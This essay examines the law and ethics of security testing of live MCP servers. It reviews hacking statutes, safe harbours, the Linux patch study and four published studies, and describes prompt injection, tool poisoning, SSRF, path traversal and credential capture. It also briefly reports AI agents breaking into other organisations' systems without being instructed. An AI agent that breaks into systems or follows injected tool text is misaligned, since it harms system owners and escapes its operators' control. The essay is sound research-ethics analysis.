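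Courts also have little guidance on an agent that does something its user didn't ask for. Under the Justice Department's rules, prosecutors must be ready to prove that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorised. This helps a researcher who reasonably believed that a server ran entirely on a private laptop when it forwarded requests to a company, but it is less help if the researcher had read the code and knew about the forwarding.

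Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, asked lawyers about AI companies whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems without being told to. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not consider a CFAA charge for such cases under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed, arguing that only the first company to which this happened could say it hadn't known what its agents might do. Kajunju's argument is stronger in ethics than in criminal law, because knowing that an agent sometimes escapes is different from intending a particular break-in. But companies will probably find it harder to excuse themselves by blaming their agents as more incidents are published.

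Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. A researcher who runs an agent would seem to be an operator, so their liability could depend on how the bill treats good-faith tests.

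### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer intending to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. This applies even if the person causes no financial loss and bypasses no security measure. Consent must come from someone entitled to control that kind of access, so permission from the otter server's author would not authorise access to the search company's internal systems.

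In the 2006 English case *DPP v. Lennon*, a teenager had sent a former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that someone who sets up a computer to receive email implicitly consents to ordinary messages, but not to a flood meant to disrupt the system. By the same logic, an open MCP endpoint might imply consent only to normal calls.

The Act as passed contains no special defence for security researchers. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one.

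EU law is clearer about terms of service. Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to punish intentional access without right that infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Its preamble states that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not, by itself, lead to criminal liability. The directive sets only a minimum, and national laws vary. Belgium and Portugal protect people who look for flaws in good faith, if they meet conditions such as reporting the flaw promptly.

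An MCP test can involve a researcher in Lisbon, a server in Virginia and a search company in London. Permission under one country's law, or a promise from its prosecutors, does not guarantee the researcher protection in the other two.

### What a safe harbour grants

A safe harbour is an organisation's published promise to treat good-faith research on its own systems as authorised. The promise rules out a lawsuit by that organisation. It also removes much of the basis for a criminal case, because whether access is unauthorised depends on what the owner allows. It can't protect a researcher from the owners of systems that the organisation does not control.

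In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research, which organisations on its platform can adopt. It covers tests of behaviour specific to AI systems, such as attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. HackerOne's older safe harbour, from 2022, covers conventional software. The AI version can be compared with GitHub's own terms:

| | GitHub's bug bounty | HackerOne's AI safe harbour |
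|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | GitHub's systems within the programme | AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls |
| Legal action | None for accidental or good-faith violations of the policy | None for good-faith AI research |
| Terms of service | Waived where they conflict with research under the programme | Limited exemptions |
| If a third party takes action | GitHub will make it known that the researcher complied, but won't defend or compensate them | The organisation supports the researcher |
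| Who judges good faith | GitHub alone | Neither side alone; if they disagree, they look to common practice |

The last row shows a weakness in GitHub's promise, because the company that might feel wronged also decides whether the researcher acted properly. GitHub partly makes up for this by inviting researchers to ask first and treating this as a significant factor in its decision. HackerOne says an organisation should not decide alone, or withdraw protection once it applies. But if an organisation did either anyway, the researcher would still need to go to court.

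GitHub also protects researchers whose reports affect another company. It may pass on the technical content, but only after that company has promised in writing not to take legal action over the report. It never shares the researcher's name without the researcher's written permission. These protections reduce the researcher's risk after an accidental discovery, but GitHub doesn't authorise the test.

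HackerOne has separate safe harbours for conventional software and AI systems, and a tool poisoning test on MCP involves both kinds of system. A server that only looks up otters contains no model, so it is conventional software, but the host that reads its descriptions is part of an AI system. Organisations can adopt either safe harbour without the other, and new programmes get the conventional one by default but have to opt in to the AI one. HackerOne says neither changes a programme's scope, the list of systems that researchers may test. An organisation can therefore display the AI badge and still leave its MCP server off the list.

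Even if the server's author adopted both safe harbours and listed the server in the programme's scope, the permission would cover only part of the otter search. The researcher could send the odd query to the author's code, but not on to the search engine, which belongs to someone else. To keep within the permission, the author could switch off forwarding during the test or replace the search engine with a simulated one.

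## Can testing without consent, or against terms of service, be ethical?

A lawful test can still harm people, and a researcher may have a good reason to break a contract. Research ethics therefore starts by considering everyone a study could affect, including people who don't own any of the systems involved.

### Four principles for computer research

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally et al., 2012) proposed four principles for research on computers and networks. Three come from the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to medical and behavioural research on people. *The Menlo Report* added the fourth, respect for law and public interest, because computer research falls under many laws that sometimes conflict.

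Suppose a remote MCP server lets agents search their users' email. A researcher who has an account suspects that the server sometimes shows one customer's messages to another, and wants to check this without asking the operator. The principles would apply as follows:

| Principle | What it asks of researchers | In the email test |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people decide whether to take part, and respect those whom the study affects indirectly | The customers haven't agreed to let a stranger see their messages |
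| Beneficence | Identify the likely harms and benefits for everyone, and reduce the harms | Confirming the leak could protect every customer, but the test itself could expose or damage their mail |
| Justice | Share burdens and benefits fairly, and don't choose targets for convenience | Small servers without a login are the easiest to test, so their owners could bear most of the burden |
| Respect for law and public interest | Check laws and contracts, be open about methods and take responsibility | The researcher reads the terms first and keeps a record of every request |

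The researcher first has to list the groups of people a test could affect, many of whom are bystanders. The server holds login tokens for its customers' mailboxes, and a successful test could expose some of these tokens to the researcher. It could also expose an email from a customer's doctor, who may never have heard of MCP. The researcher can't ask these people for consent in advance because there is no way to know whose data will appear.

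US rules for research on people allow an ethics board to waive consent under four conditions, which *The Menlo Report* lists:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver doesn't harm the subjects' rights and welfare.
- The research would be impracticable without the waiver.
- The subjects receive relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

A researcher who opens two accounts and checks whether one can read the other's mail might meet the first two conditions, but one who collects any strangers' messages the server returns would not. The third condition is hard to meet because, even though asking every customer is impracticable, the researcher can email the operator. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues suggest that a network's operator can sometimes consent for its customers when researchers can't reach them individually.

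Beneficence allows a study to carry some risk. The group recommends comparing that risk with those people already face in ordinary use, such as crashes and malicious software, and warns that avoiding all risk would discourage useful research. Only benefits to society count, so a publication or a bug bounty payment doesn't justify exposing anyone's mail.

These principles are voluntary. Before the final version appeared, the privacy group EPIC (2012) urged the US Department of Homeland Security, which funded the project, to follow privacy law instead of adopting unenforceable principles.

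### The Linux patch study

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota ran an experiment on people who had not agreed to it. They tested whether someone could slip security flaws into open-source software through patches, which are proposed changes to the code. Each patch seemed to make a small improvement but would have introduced a serious flaw. The researchers called these patches "hypocrite commits" and tried them on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

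In August 2020 the researchers sent the patches under false identities, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. The kernel's maintainers, who review such patches, didn't know they were part of an experiment. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that a later review found that none of the deliberately faulty code had reached the main version of the kernel.

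In April 2021, the university sent more patches that the maintainers considered useless. The researchers said these belonged to a different project, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior developers, suspected another experiment. "This is not ok, it is wasting our time," he wrote in a message quoted by It's FOSS, and he banned the university from contributing.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then organised a new review of 435 earlier contributions linked to the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The board's initial impression was that the vast majority had been made in good faith, according to its message reproduced in Corbet's *A statement on the UMN mess* (2021). Most of the work thus came from lost trust, because after a few deceptive patches the maintainers felt they had to recheck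 hundreds of honest ones.

In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota's computer science department apologised for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed". The Linux Technical Advisory Board recommended that it work with researchers to write a guide to best practices, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*.

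Two ethics checks had failed to prevent this. The first was the university's ethics board. The researchers said they did not seek its approval at first, and that it later decided the study was not research on human subjects. That decision is understandable, since they were studying how a project handles patches and not collecting personal details, but the maintainers' time and trust were still at stake. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues had recommended in 2012 that reviewers ask whether a study could harm people, instead of whether people are its subjects. The second check was peer review at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, which accepted the paper for 2021. The researchers withdrew it after the ban.

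They could have asked the project's leaders to approve a test at an unannounced time. Companies often test their staff this way, with fake phishing emails. The reviewers would still not have known about the test, but someone responsible for the project would have agreed to it and could have stopped it.

Unlike the Linux study, most MCP tests send input to a program and don't set out to deceive anyone. The closest parallel is submitting a test server to a marketplace to see whether its reviewers notice, as OX Security did. Planting a fake bug report in a stranger's public repository also takes up the time of whoever reads it.

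### What security conferences ask researchers to explain

The Linux study contributed to stricter rules at conferences. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 security researchers, and nine mentioned the Linux study when explaining why the field had become more sensitive to ethics. One senior researcher considered it only a catalyst for changes already under way.

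The rules still differ. USENIX, the association behind one of the four leading security conferences, required an ethics appendix in every paper for 2026 but only strongly encourages one for 2027. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires a statement from everyone who submits a paper, while ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* requires one if the work raises ethical concerns.

| Conference | What authors have to explain about tests on live systems |
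|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Possible harm to the provider and its users, why the test was necessary and which risks remained |
| USENIX Security 2027 | No fixed requirement, but reviewers judge the ethics of every paper and can ask for more information |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Steps taken to limit harm and disruption to systems the authors don't own |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Risks, benefits and steps to reduce harm, with the USENIX 2026 rules as detailed guidance |

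The IEEE conference now counts wasting staff time as a harm, along with upsetting or confusing a system's owners. Its 2026 rules had no such clause on live systems. The Linux study would have caused harm under the new definition even if no faulty code had come close to entering the kernel.

None of these conferences bans testing without consent. Under the USENIX guidelines for 2026, researchers should consider other methods, including more difficult ones, and make the experiment as small as possible. An earlier study's use of the same method isn't sufficient justification, and neither is approval from a university's ethics board. Researchers who break terms of service must at least have weighed the risks and concluded that breaking the terms was appropriate, but they may leave their reasons out of the paper. According to the guidelines, the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research.

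Reviewers usually see a study only after the researchers have finished it, so they can enforce these rules by rejecting the paper, but it is too late to prevent any harm. The rules also don't apply to security companies that publish on their own blogs, and those companies produce much of the evidence on MCP. Even at conferences, researchers may treat the rules as a formality. When USENIX first required an ethics section, for 2025, it rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, mostly because the section was missing. Several of the researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed feared that too many rules would lead people to have a language model write the section.

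### The case for testing without consent

Users of a hosted server can't inspect the code it runs, so someone who wants to know whether the email server mixes up its customers has to test the running service or take the operator's word for it.

This shows that outsiders need to test hosted servers, but they could still ask permission first. However, operators can refuse, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. Suppose that 20 of 100 servers have a serious flaw. If the operators of 50 sound servers and 2 flawed ones agree to a test, the researcher finds flaws in 2 of 52 servers, or about 4%, when the true rate is 20%.

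A researcher can partly correct for this by publishing the number of refusals. In the example, 48 servers would remain untested, so readers would know only that the true rate lies between 2% and 50%. That range is wide but accurate. Customers may also reasonably treat a refusal as a warning.

Attackers look for flaws without asking permission. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that without widespread testing, foreign adversaries would still find the flaws in AI systems, but the public would not know about them. They also claim that safety testing adds no safety risks. This is plausible for many of the tests they had in mind, in which a researcher questions a model through a personal account, but less convincing for a live MCP server, where a test might delete a customer's email.

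An attacker's behaviour doesn't give anyone else permission to test a server. But it does affect how much risk a test adds, because a server on the open internet probably receives hostile requests already, and an additional, harmless request changes little.

### The case against

A researcher sees the request and the response but not what the server does in between. A test query might start an expensive job or send someone an email. If the server stores the text, another customer's agent could read it weeks later and follow it as an instruction. Researchers can reduce these risks by using only their own data, choosing read-only tools, and stopping at the first sign of a flaw. They can't eliminate the risks, because a server's description of a tool may be wrong.

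Tests also take up other people's time, often volunteers'. Suppose a researcher sends an odd request to 10,000 servers, and 2% of the owners notice and spend three hours investigating. Together they spend 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, on an experiment that took the researcher perhaps an afternoon. They would spend much less time if each request identified the researcher and linked to an explanation. However, a researcher who wants to know whether owners notice an attack can't do this.

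Open-source projects depend on people reading bug reports and patches from strangers. If maintainers start to suspect that these are experiments, they may ignore real warnings. Undiscovered flaws also damage trust, as postmark-mcp did when it copied its users' emails to its developer, but a researcher can often expose such a server by reading its code, without deceiving anyone.

Researchers who test without consent also decide for themselves whether the test is ethical, and they have a stake in the answer. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013), in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, point to the pressure to publish, win tenure and deliver on grants. Alarming results also help security companies sell their products. The server's owner is no more neutral, so it is better for an independent person with technical knowledge to review the plan before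 the test. University boards often lack that knowledge. Hantke and colleagues describe proposals for researchers to register their plans in advance or for institutions to share specialised boards, but ethics review at the leading conferences still takes place mainly after researchers submit their papers.

I think the case for testing without consent is strong when an ordinary user might send the same request and it is unlikely to reach anyone else's data, as with reading a public server's list of tools. The case is weak for attempts to exploit a flaw, because the researcher can usually report a well-founded suspicion without proving it on strangers' data. The hardest cases arise when an operator ignores such a report and many people remain at risk. Even then, a limited test with the researcher's own accounts is much easier to defend than one that opens other people's mail.

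### When the terms forbid research

Terms of service raise a separate question, because they can forbid a test that harms nobody. A researcher might run a poisoned server on a private laptop but test it with a hosted model, and the model's provider may prohibit attempts to manipulate the model. The researcher owns the server and has consented to the test, but the test could still break a contract.

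Whether it is ethical to break a clause depends partly on whom the clause protects. A ban on accessing other customers' data protects those customers, and breaking it wrongs them. A ban on all adversarial testing may deter misuse, but it also protects the provider from criticism. *The Menlo Report* says researchers should normally respect contracts. It makes an exception when laws conflict with one another or with the public interest, in which case researchers need an ethically defensible reason for their choice and must accept the consequences. The exception mentions only laws, but it arguably covers terms of service too, since it would be odd to treat a company's terms as more binding than a statute.

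*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None of these policies fully protected outside researchers. The safe harbours that existed mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts, rather than attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

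The group knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect the researchers' identities. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. The group's evidence about researchers' fears comes from informal discussions among its members and their colleagues. It acknowledges that this sample, which includes nobody whom the terms deterred from starting research, is skewed.

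Longpre and colleagues propose that companies add a technical safe harbour to the legal one. A company would also promise not to penalise good-faith researchers' accounts, and would offer an independent appeal if it suspended one by mistake. In return, researchers would stay within the agreed systems, report flaws promptly and avoid harming users. If they came across someone else's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

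Companies have moved slowly since then. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024. Klyman and colleagues reported that, by June, several companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government forced them to. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025), by members of the same group, still found no major developer with comprehensive protections. HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research has since addressed one of the group's main complaints, because companies that adopt it are no longer the sole judges of whether a researcher acted in good faith.

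The group asks companies to grant permission and does not argue that researchers may test without it. The paper is therefore good evidence that AI companies should change their terms, but only indirect support for breaking them. A researcher who breaks them also has to consider colleagues, since a suspended account could end a doctoral student's project. USENIX expects research teams to let their most junior members decide what is right for them.

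### Does this argument apply to a small maintainer?

Much of the argument depends on the size and power of AI companies. Their models have hundreds of millions of users, outsiders can't examine most of them, and the companies control who gets an account. A hobbyist who publishes an MCP server usually has few users, and anyone can run a copy of the code. Researchers therefore have little need to test the live server, and so little excuse for doing it without permission.

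A small maintainer can't be expected to run an access programme or an appeals process. But they could write a short note, in perhaps an hour, that gives a contact address, permits good-faith tests and names the systems that are off limits. The note should also warn researchers if the server forwards requests to another company.

A company's size matters less when its server is closed or handles sensitive data. A two-person company that hosts an email server could expose thousands of mailboxes, and its customers have as much reason to want it tested as a large provider's customers do. Its small staff is a reason to test more gently and to offer help with the repair.

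Some maintainers won't answer because they have abandoned the project. Their silence isn't consent to testing. If the server is still running, the researcher can instead warn the hosting company, which can take it offline without anyone having to demonstrate the flaw on the users' data.

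## How have researchers tested live MCP services, and what did they find?

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested live MCP services that belonged to other people, and none of the published accounts mentions permission from the owners. Some tests only checked whether a server requires a login. In others, researchers ran commands on production machines, which serve a company's real customers. The studies found serious flaws, several of which the owners have since fixed. But some researchers went further into other people's systems than their main findings required.

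### How many servers work without a login?

A researcher can often tell whether a server requires a login just by connecting to it. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices and services, and found 28,715 possible addresses. A script then sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection, and 7,973 responded as live MCP servers would. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

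| How the server identifies callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key (a long-lived password for programs) | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server that offers otter searches to the public may not need a login, so a missing one isn't always a mistake. Most of the open servers the team sampled at random were tests or demonstrations that didn't appear to hold sensitive data. The team didn't report how many it sampled, so the share of dangerous ones is unknown.

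One open server, which its owner had meant for internal use, gave access to a company's customer database. Anyone who connected could query over 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The team reported the problem to the company.

The researchers don't explain how much of this data they saw. Their ethics section lists the actions they limited their tests to, such as opening connections and checking how applications register. Querying a customer database isn't on the list. They also write that they used no "issued tokens" to access real user data, but this server didn't require a token. They must have seen something, because they knew what the records contained, though a few responses could have been enough to show them that.

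For *Exposed by Design* (2026), Padilla, an independent researcher, searched eleven sources in July 2026, including package registries and MCP marketplaces. Four rounds of scanning confirmed 640 live servers. Padilla actively tested 414 of them and found that 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth.

The 91.8% figure counts servers without OAuth, some of which may still require a fixed token or an API key. Padilla lists these alternatives in the results but later refers to "the 91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers". The record of the 21 July round gives a better estimate of the share without any authentication, as 106 of 464 confirmed servers (22.8%) required no credential when a client called a tool. The number of poorly protected servers may be higher, since Padilla also reports that fixed tokens were often empty or predictable.

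This is still about half of the 40.55% that Zhou and colleagues found. The two studies used different sources, and their definitions may also differ. Padilla's figure concerns tool calls, while Zhou and colleagues describe a script that opened a connection and recorded how the server handled authentication. Some servers may accept a connection from anyone but require a credential for each call. Zhou and colleagues also checked manually and found 32 servers that the script had counted under OAuth but that needed no authentication.

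The set of online servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Any percentage therefore applies only to the servers that were online and visible to search engines in a particular week.

### How logins fail

An application usually has to register with an authorisation server before it can ask users to log in. Many MCP servers let applications register automatically, because developers can't register by hand with thousands of servers. The application supplies a return address when it registers. After a user approves access, the authorisation server sends a short-lived login code to that address, and the application exchanges the code for a token.

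Zhou and colleagues tested this process on 119 servers. On 114 of them, anyone could register with any return address. An attacker could therefore register their own address and send a user a link to the consent page. If the user approved, the attacker would receive the login code and could take over the user's session.

| Weakness | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Accepts any return address at registration | 114 |
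| Lets a client omit or weaken the one-time secret that makes a stolen login code useless | 81 |
| Doesn't show the return address on the consent page | 72 |
| Accepts a return address that doesn't match the registered one | 28 |
| Five rarer weaknesses | 3 to 12 each |

Every server had at least one weakness. The team's software raised 379 alerts, and manual checks dismissed 54 of them, so other researchers shouldn't rely on the software's unchecked results. The team reports the remaining 325 as confirmed flaws, although its counts for the nine types add up to 335.

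"Every server" also refers to only 119 servers, about 5% of the 2,428 OAuth servers. Of those 2,428, 1,118 advertised automatic registration, and the team then removed duplicates, servers that didn't work and 316 servers behind strict company access controls. This selection probably left out many of the best-protected servers. The most common weakness is also less serious than one that exposes customer records to anyone, because an attacker still has to persuade a user to open a link and approve access.

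The researchers used their own accounts and browser sessions for these tests. If a complete attack would have required taking over another person's account, they stopped once they had confirmed the weakness and tested the rest of the attack in a controlled environment. They also report that they put no heavy load on the servers and didn't use the tokens they obtained to read or change real users' data.

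The tests left some traces. To check whether a server accepted any return address, the team had to register an application with it, and the paper doesn't mention deleting these registrations. An unused registration is a small change, and the servers are open to registration, but operators may have had to work out where the unfamiliar entries came from.

On 81 of the 119 servers, the user also had to log in to an outside service. For example, an MCP server for the note-taking product Notion requests access to the user's Notion account. Some of the altered login requests therefore probably passed through the systems of companies that didn't run the MCP server. The researchers had a right to use their own accounts with those companies, but the companies' terms may have forbidden the tests.

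Zhou and colleagues describe running active tests and reporting flaws to the affected vendors. Nine of the flaws received CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of known flaws. Padilla wrongly claims that their study only checked for authentication and reported nothing to vendors.

### Attack inputs on 414 servers

Padilla tested much more than logins. The study's test software, Corvus, sent live servers the kinds of input an attacker would use to make tools run commands, change database queries, open files outside their folder and contact internal addresses. It also sent malformed messages to see how the servers would react.

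Padilla manually confirmed 68 flaws, in three cases with these results:

- A document-search server put a user's search text directly into a database query. The test input made the query match extra rows, and the response became much larger. The maintainer has released a fix.
- A server that fetched web pages accepted any address, including that of the service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. The operator now limits the tool to approved addresses.
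- A server with its own language model inserted users' text into the model's instructions without separating the two. Padilla's text then appeared in the model's answers. This flaw also has a fix.

These repairs benefit the servers' users. But the evidence for the second flaw is weaker than Padilla suggests. The request for the credential service took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the service and that the credentials were therefore accessible, but a long delay could also mean that the server tried to connect and timed out. The server probably accepted a forbidden address, but the test doesn't show that an attacker could have obtained the credentials.

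Corvus flagged many more problems than Padilla confirmed. For example, it reported command injection on 38 servers and tool poisoning on 47. Padilla advises readers to treat such counts as estimates, because nobody has measured how often the software is wrong. The 68 confirmed flaws are more reliable, but the same person designed the tests and checked the results.

The paper also reports 687 tools that run operating-system commands without requiring authentication. Padilla identified them from their names, descriptions and input fields, and sent only harmless test commands, so 687 is a count of tools that seem able to run commands. One server may offer several of these tools, and some may run in a sandbox where a command can do little damage.

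### Could the tests have changed anything?

Padilla writes that the tests did not change the state of any server. This is hard to guarantee, because Corvus submitted test inputs to every tool a server offered, and Padilla doesn't describe excluding tools that send emails or delete records.

In one test, Corvus sent a false tool definition inside an ordinary call and then checked whether it had entered the server's list of tools. If the server was vulnerable, the test might have left the false definition where other users' agents could read it. Padilla doesn't say whether this ever happened.

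The study excluded tests that try to overload a server, but malformed messages can also crash a badly written one. An experimental server run by one developer is more likely to be badly written than a large company's service.

Padilla cites the Menlo principles and argues that the study respected people because all the servers were publicly reachable without authentication. But Padilla also believes some of the servers that disappeared between rounds were running on developers' own laptops, and those developers may not have known that strangers could reach them. Others ran on rented machines at companies such as Vercel and Railway, and Padilla doesn't mention getting permission from those companies either.

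The claim about authentication also conflicts with the results. Padilla writes that all testing involved servers "with no authentication requirement", yet 34 of the 414 tested servers had OAuth, and others used fixed tokens or API keys. Perhaps some servers offered a login without enforcing it. Padilla also reports never obtaining, trying or bypassing a credential, but one of the listed test modules is for bypassing OAuth. The paper doesn't reconcile the two.

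### Conflicting statements about data and speed

Padilla describes the handling of other people's data in several places, and the descriptions don't quite agree:

| Part of the paper | What it states about data |
|---|---|
| Threat model | No user data collected or kept beyond the minimum needed to classify a flaw |
| Description of Corvus | Each finding includes the request and the server's response as evidence |
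| Scope of the tests | No credentials, user data or cloud metadata from the SSRF tests kept or disclosed beyond the evidence in the report on the flaw |
| Ethics section | No personal data collected or kept; no content from the cloud credential service retrieved or stored; no database content read or kept |

The promise in the ethics section is absolute, but the threat model and the scope section allow exceptions. These statements could all be true if the exceptions never came up or if Padilla removed the responses from the records, but the paper gives neither explanation.

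Data that a researcher has "not read" may still have been sent to the researcher's computer, as the database test shows. Padilla detected the flaw because the server returned more rows than it should have, and the software could measure the size of the response only after those rows arrived. Padilla may never have looked at them, and the documents in that database may have been harmless, but the same test on a customer database would have retrieved customers' records.

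The methods and ethics sections also differ on probing speed. The methods section describes a limit of three simultaneous connections to each shared hosting platform, with "unrestricted" probing of all other domains. The ethics section gives a limit of one connection for servers with only a numerical address. The methods section is describing the search for servers, so the stricter limit may have applied only to the later tests. Even so, neither section gives a limit for a small server with its own domain name.

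A limit on connections doesn't limit the number of requests either, because Corvus saves time by sending several at once over a connection. This would hardly affect a large service, but it might slow down a hobbyist's server for its other users. Because of these gaps, readers can't tell from the paper how careful the tests were, though the gaps don't show that Padilla harmed anyone.

### A recovered credential at Smithery

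In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, discovered a path traversal flaw in Smithery. Smithery is a registry that also builds and runs servers from code that developers submit. The researchers submitted their own server with a build setting that pointed outside its folder, which gave them access to files on Smithery's build machine.

According to the company's account, published that October, they then proceeded in several steps:

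1. They obtained a list of the files in the build user's home folder.
2. They retrieved a configuration file that contained a credential for Fly.io, the cloud company where Smithery ran its servers.
3. They used the credential to list the applications in Smithery's account. There were 3,243, most of them MCP servers that Smithery hosted for others.
4. They ran a harmless command on one hosted machine, which showed that they had full administrator rights.
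5. They installed a program on a hosted server and recorded its incoming traffic. One request contained an API key that a client had sent.

Smithery appears to have put the credential on the build machine to store finished server packages. It should have allowed only storage, but it also gave control over the machines themselves. An attacker could have used one faulty build setting to reach thousands of servers and the keys their users sent them. This finding probably had the largest potential impact of any in the four studies.

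The published account doesn't show whose server the researchers recorded or whose key they captured. The key was for Brave, which offers a search service. If the researchers set up the server and sent the request themselves, no outsider's data was involved. If it was a customer's server, they intercepted a stranger's traffic and obtained a working credential. The company hid the key and the server's name in its post, which protects the owner but prevents readers from finding out whose they were.

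For the command in step 4, the visible characters in the machine's application name match the first hosted server in the list that GitGuardian printed. The researchers may have chosen that server because it was first, though it could also have been their own.

Using the credential was also legally riskier than anything in the studies by Padilla and by Zhou and colleagues. US hacking law clearly covers using someone else's credential without permission, and the account mentions no permission from Smithery or Fly.io. Smithery could perhaps have approved tests of its own build system, but Fly.io owned the machines. The account also doesn't mention removing the recording program or deleting the recorded traffic.

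GitGuardian found the path traversal flaw on 10 June and reported the complete attack on 13 June. Smithery replied the same day, replaced the credential on 14 June and finished the repair on 15 June. The quick response limited the danger, and Smithery's users benefited from the discovery. But the researchers spent up to three days extending the attack while the flaw remained unfixed. If they had reported it on 10 June, Smithery might have fixed it sooner.

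According to the post's summary, the flaw "compromised thousands of AI servers", but in the body of the post the researchers describe running commands on only one or two. They could have controlled the rest, and they report no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaw.

### Commands on live platforms

OX Security ran commands on six live platforms while researching how MCP applications start local servers, a design that Anthropic defends. The platforms had "real paying customers", according to OX's report, as quoted in CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026).

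The best-documented case is Letta, a platform for building AI agents. Its website let users add only remote MCP servers. The researchers learned from Letta's published code that the site's backend would also accept a local server, which meant starting a program of the user's choice. OX Security reports that they logged in as users, altered a request and ran commands on Letta's production servers.

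OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* reports that a similar flaw affected the production servers of DocsGPT, another open-source project. Letta and DocsGPT have both repaired their official sites. The company doesn't name the six platforms as a group, but these are presumably two of them.

The write-ups mention no permission from the platforms. They also don't explain what the commands did, whether the researchers could see customers' data or whether the researchers left anything behind. The researchers' Letta account entitled them to use the service, but presumably not to run their own programs on its machines.

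The harm such a command can do depends partly on the machine it runs on. Some vendors rejected OX Security's reports because their products run users' code in a sandbox, away from other users' data. OX Security accepts this argument but points out that an attacker could still steal computing power or use the machine to hide their location. It doesn't say which of the six platforms, if any, had a sandbox.

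The research sounds much more aggressive in a sentence quoted by CSO Online, according to which the exploit allowed the researchers to run commands on the six services "and to take over thousands of public servers". This could mean that they took over the servers or only that they could have. The second reading is more likely, since the company's own summary reports successful commands on only six platforms and describes the thousands of servers as exposed. Taking over thousands of strangers' servers would have been by far the most invasive test in this field.

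### A test server in nine marketplaces

OX Security also tested whether marketplaces check the MCP servers they list. It submitted a harmless proof of concept to eleven marketplaces. Nine published it, GitHub rejected it and Cline didn't respond, according to *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (bdtechtalks).

OX Security's descriptions of this test vary. Its paper *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* states that nine marketplaces accepted "a malicious server with no review", but the submitted server was harmless, and a marketplace could have reviewed it and accepted it for good reason. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the company suggests, especially because it doesn't explain in its accounts what a competent reviewer should have noticed.

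The result is still worrying because the submission was meant to show how a listing could run commands on a user's machine, and a careful reviewer would probably have questioned it. GitHub's rejection shows that a marketplace can stop such a submission, although the accounts don't include GitHub's reasons.

In this test, the researchers changed what other people saw, because users of nine marketplaces could find a listing that existed only as an experiment. It is unclear from the accounts how long the listing stayed up, whether anyone installed it or whether the company removed it. Reviewers who didn't know about the experiment may also have spent time reviewing it, though probably far less than the Linux maintainers lost to the patch study.

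### Which steps did the findings need?

Zhou and colleagues needed to open connections to learn which servers require a login, and to register at least one application with each server to test return addresses. In the case of the customer database, however, they could have warned the owner as soon as they saw that an internal customer tool was open to everyone. They might have needed one response to tell real records from sample data, but the number of records only made the example more striking.

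Collecting Padilla's figures on authentication did not require attack inputs. Testing a private copy would probably have been enough for many of the individual flaws, because the reports on them concern published software packages. A live test adds evidence that someone is running the faulty version on the open internet, which helps estimate how many people are at risk, but the maintainer can fix the code without that evidence.

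Padilla could have run a less intrusive test on the server that accepted any web address. Padilla's software could also direct a server to an address Padilla controlled, which would have shown that the tool lacked a proper check without requesting the credentials of someone else's cloud machine. This test wouldn't have shown whether the server could reach internal addresses, but the owner could have checked that.

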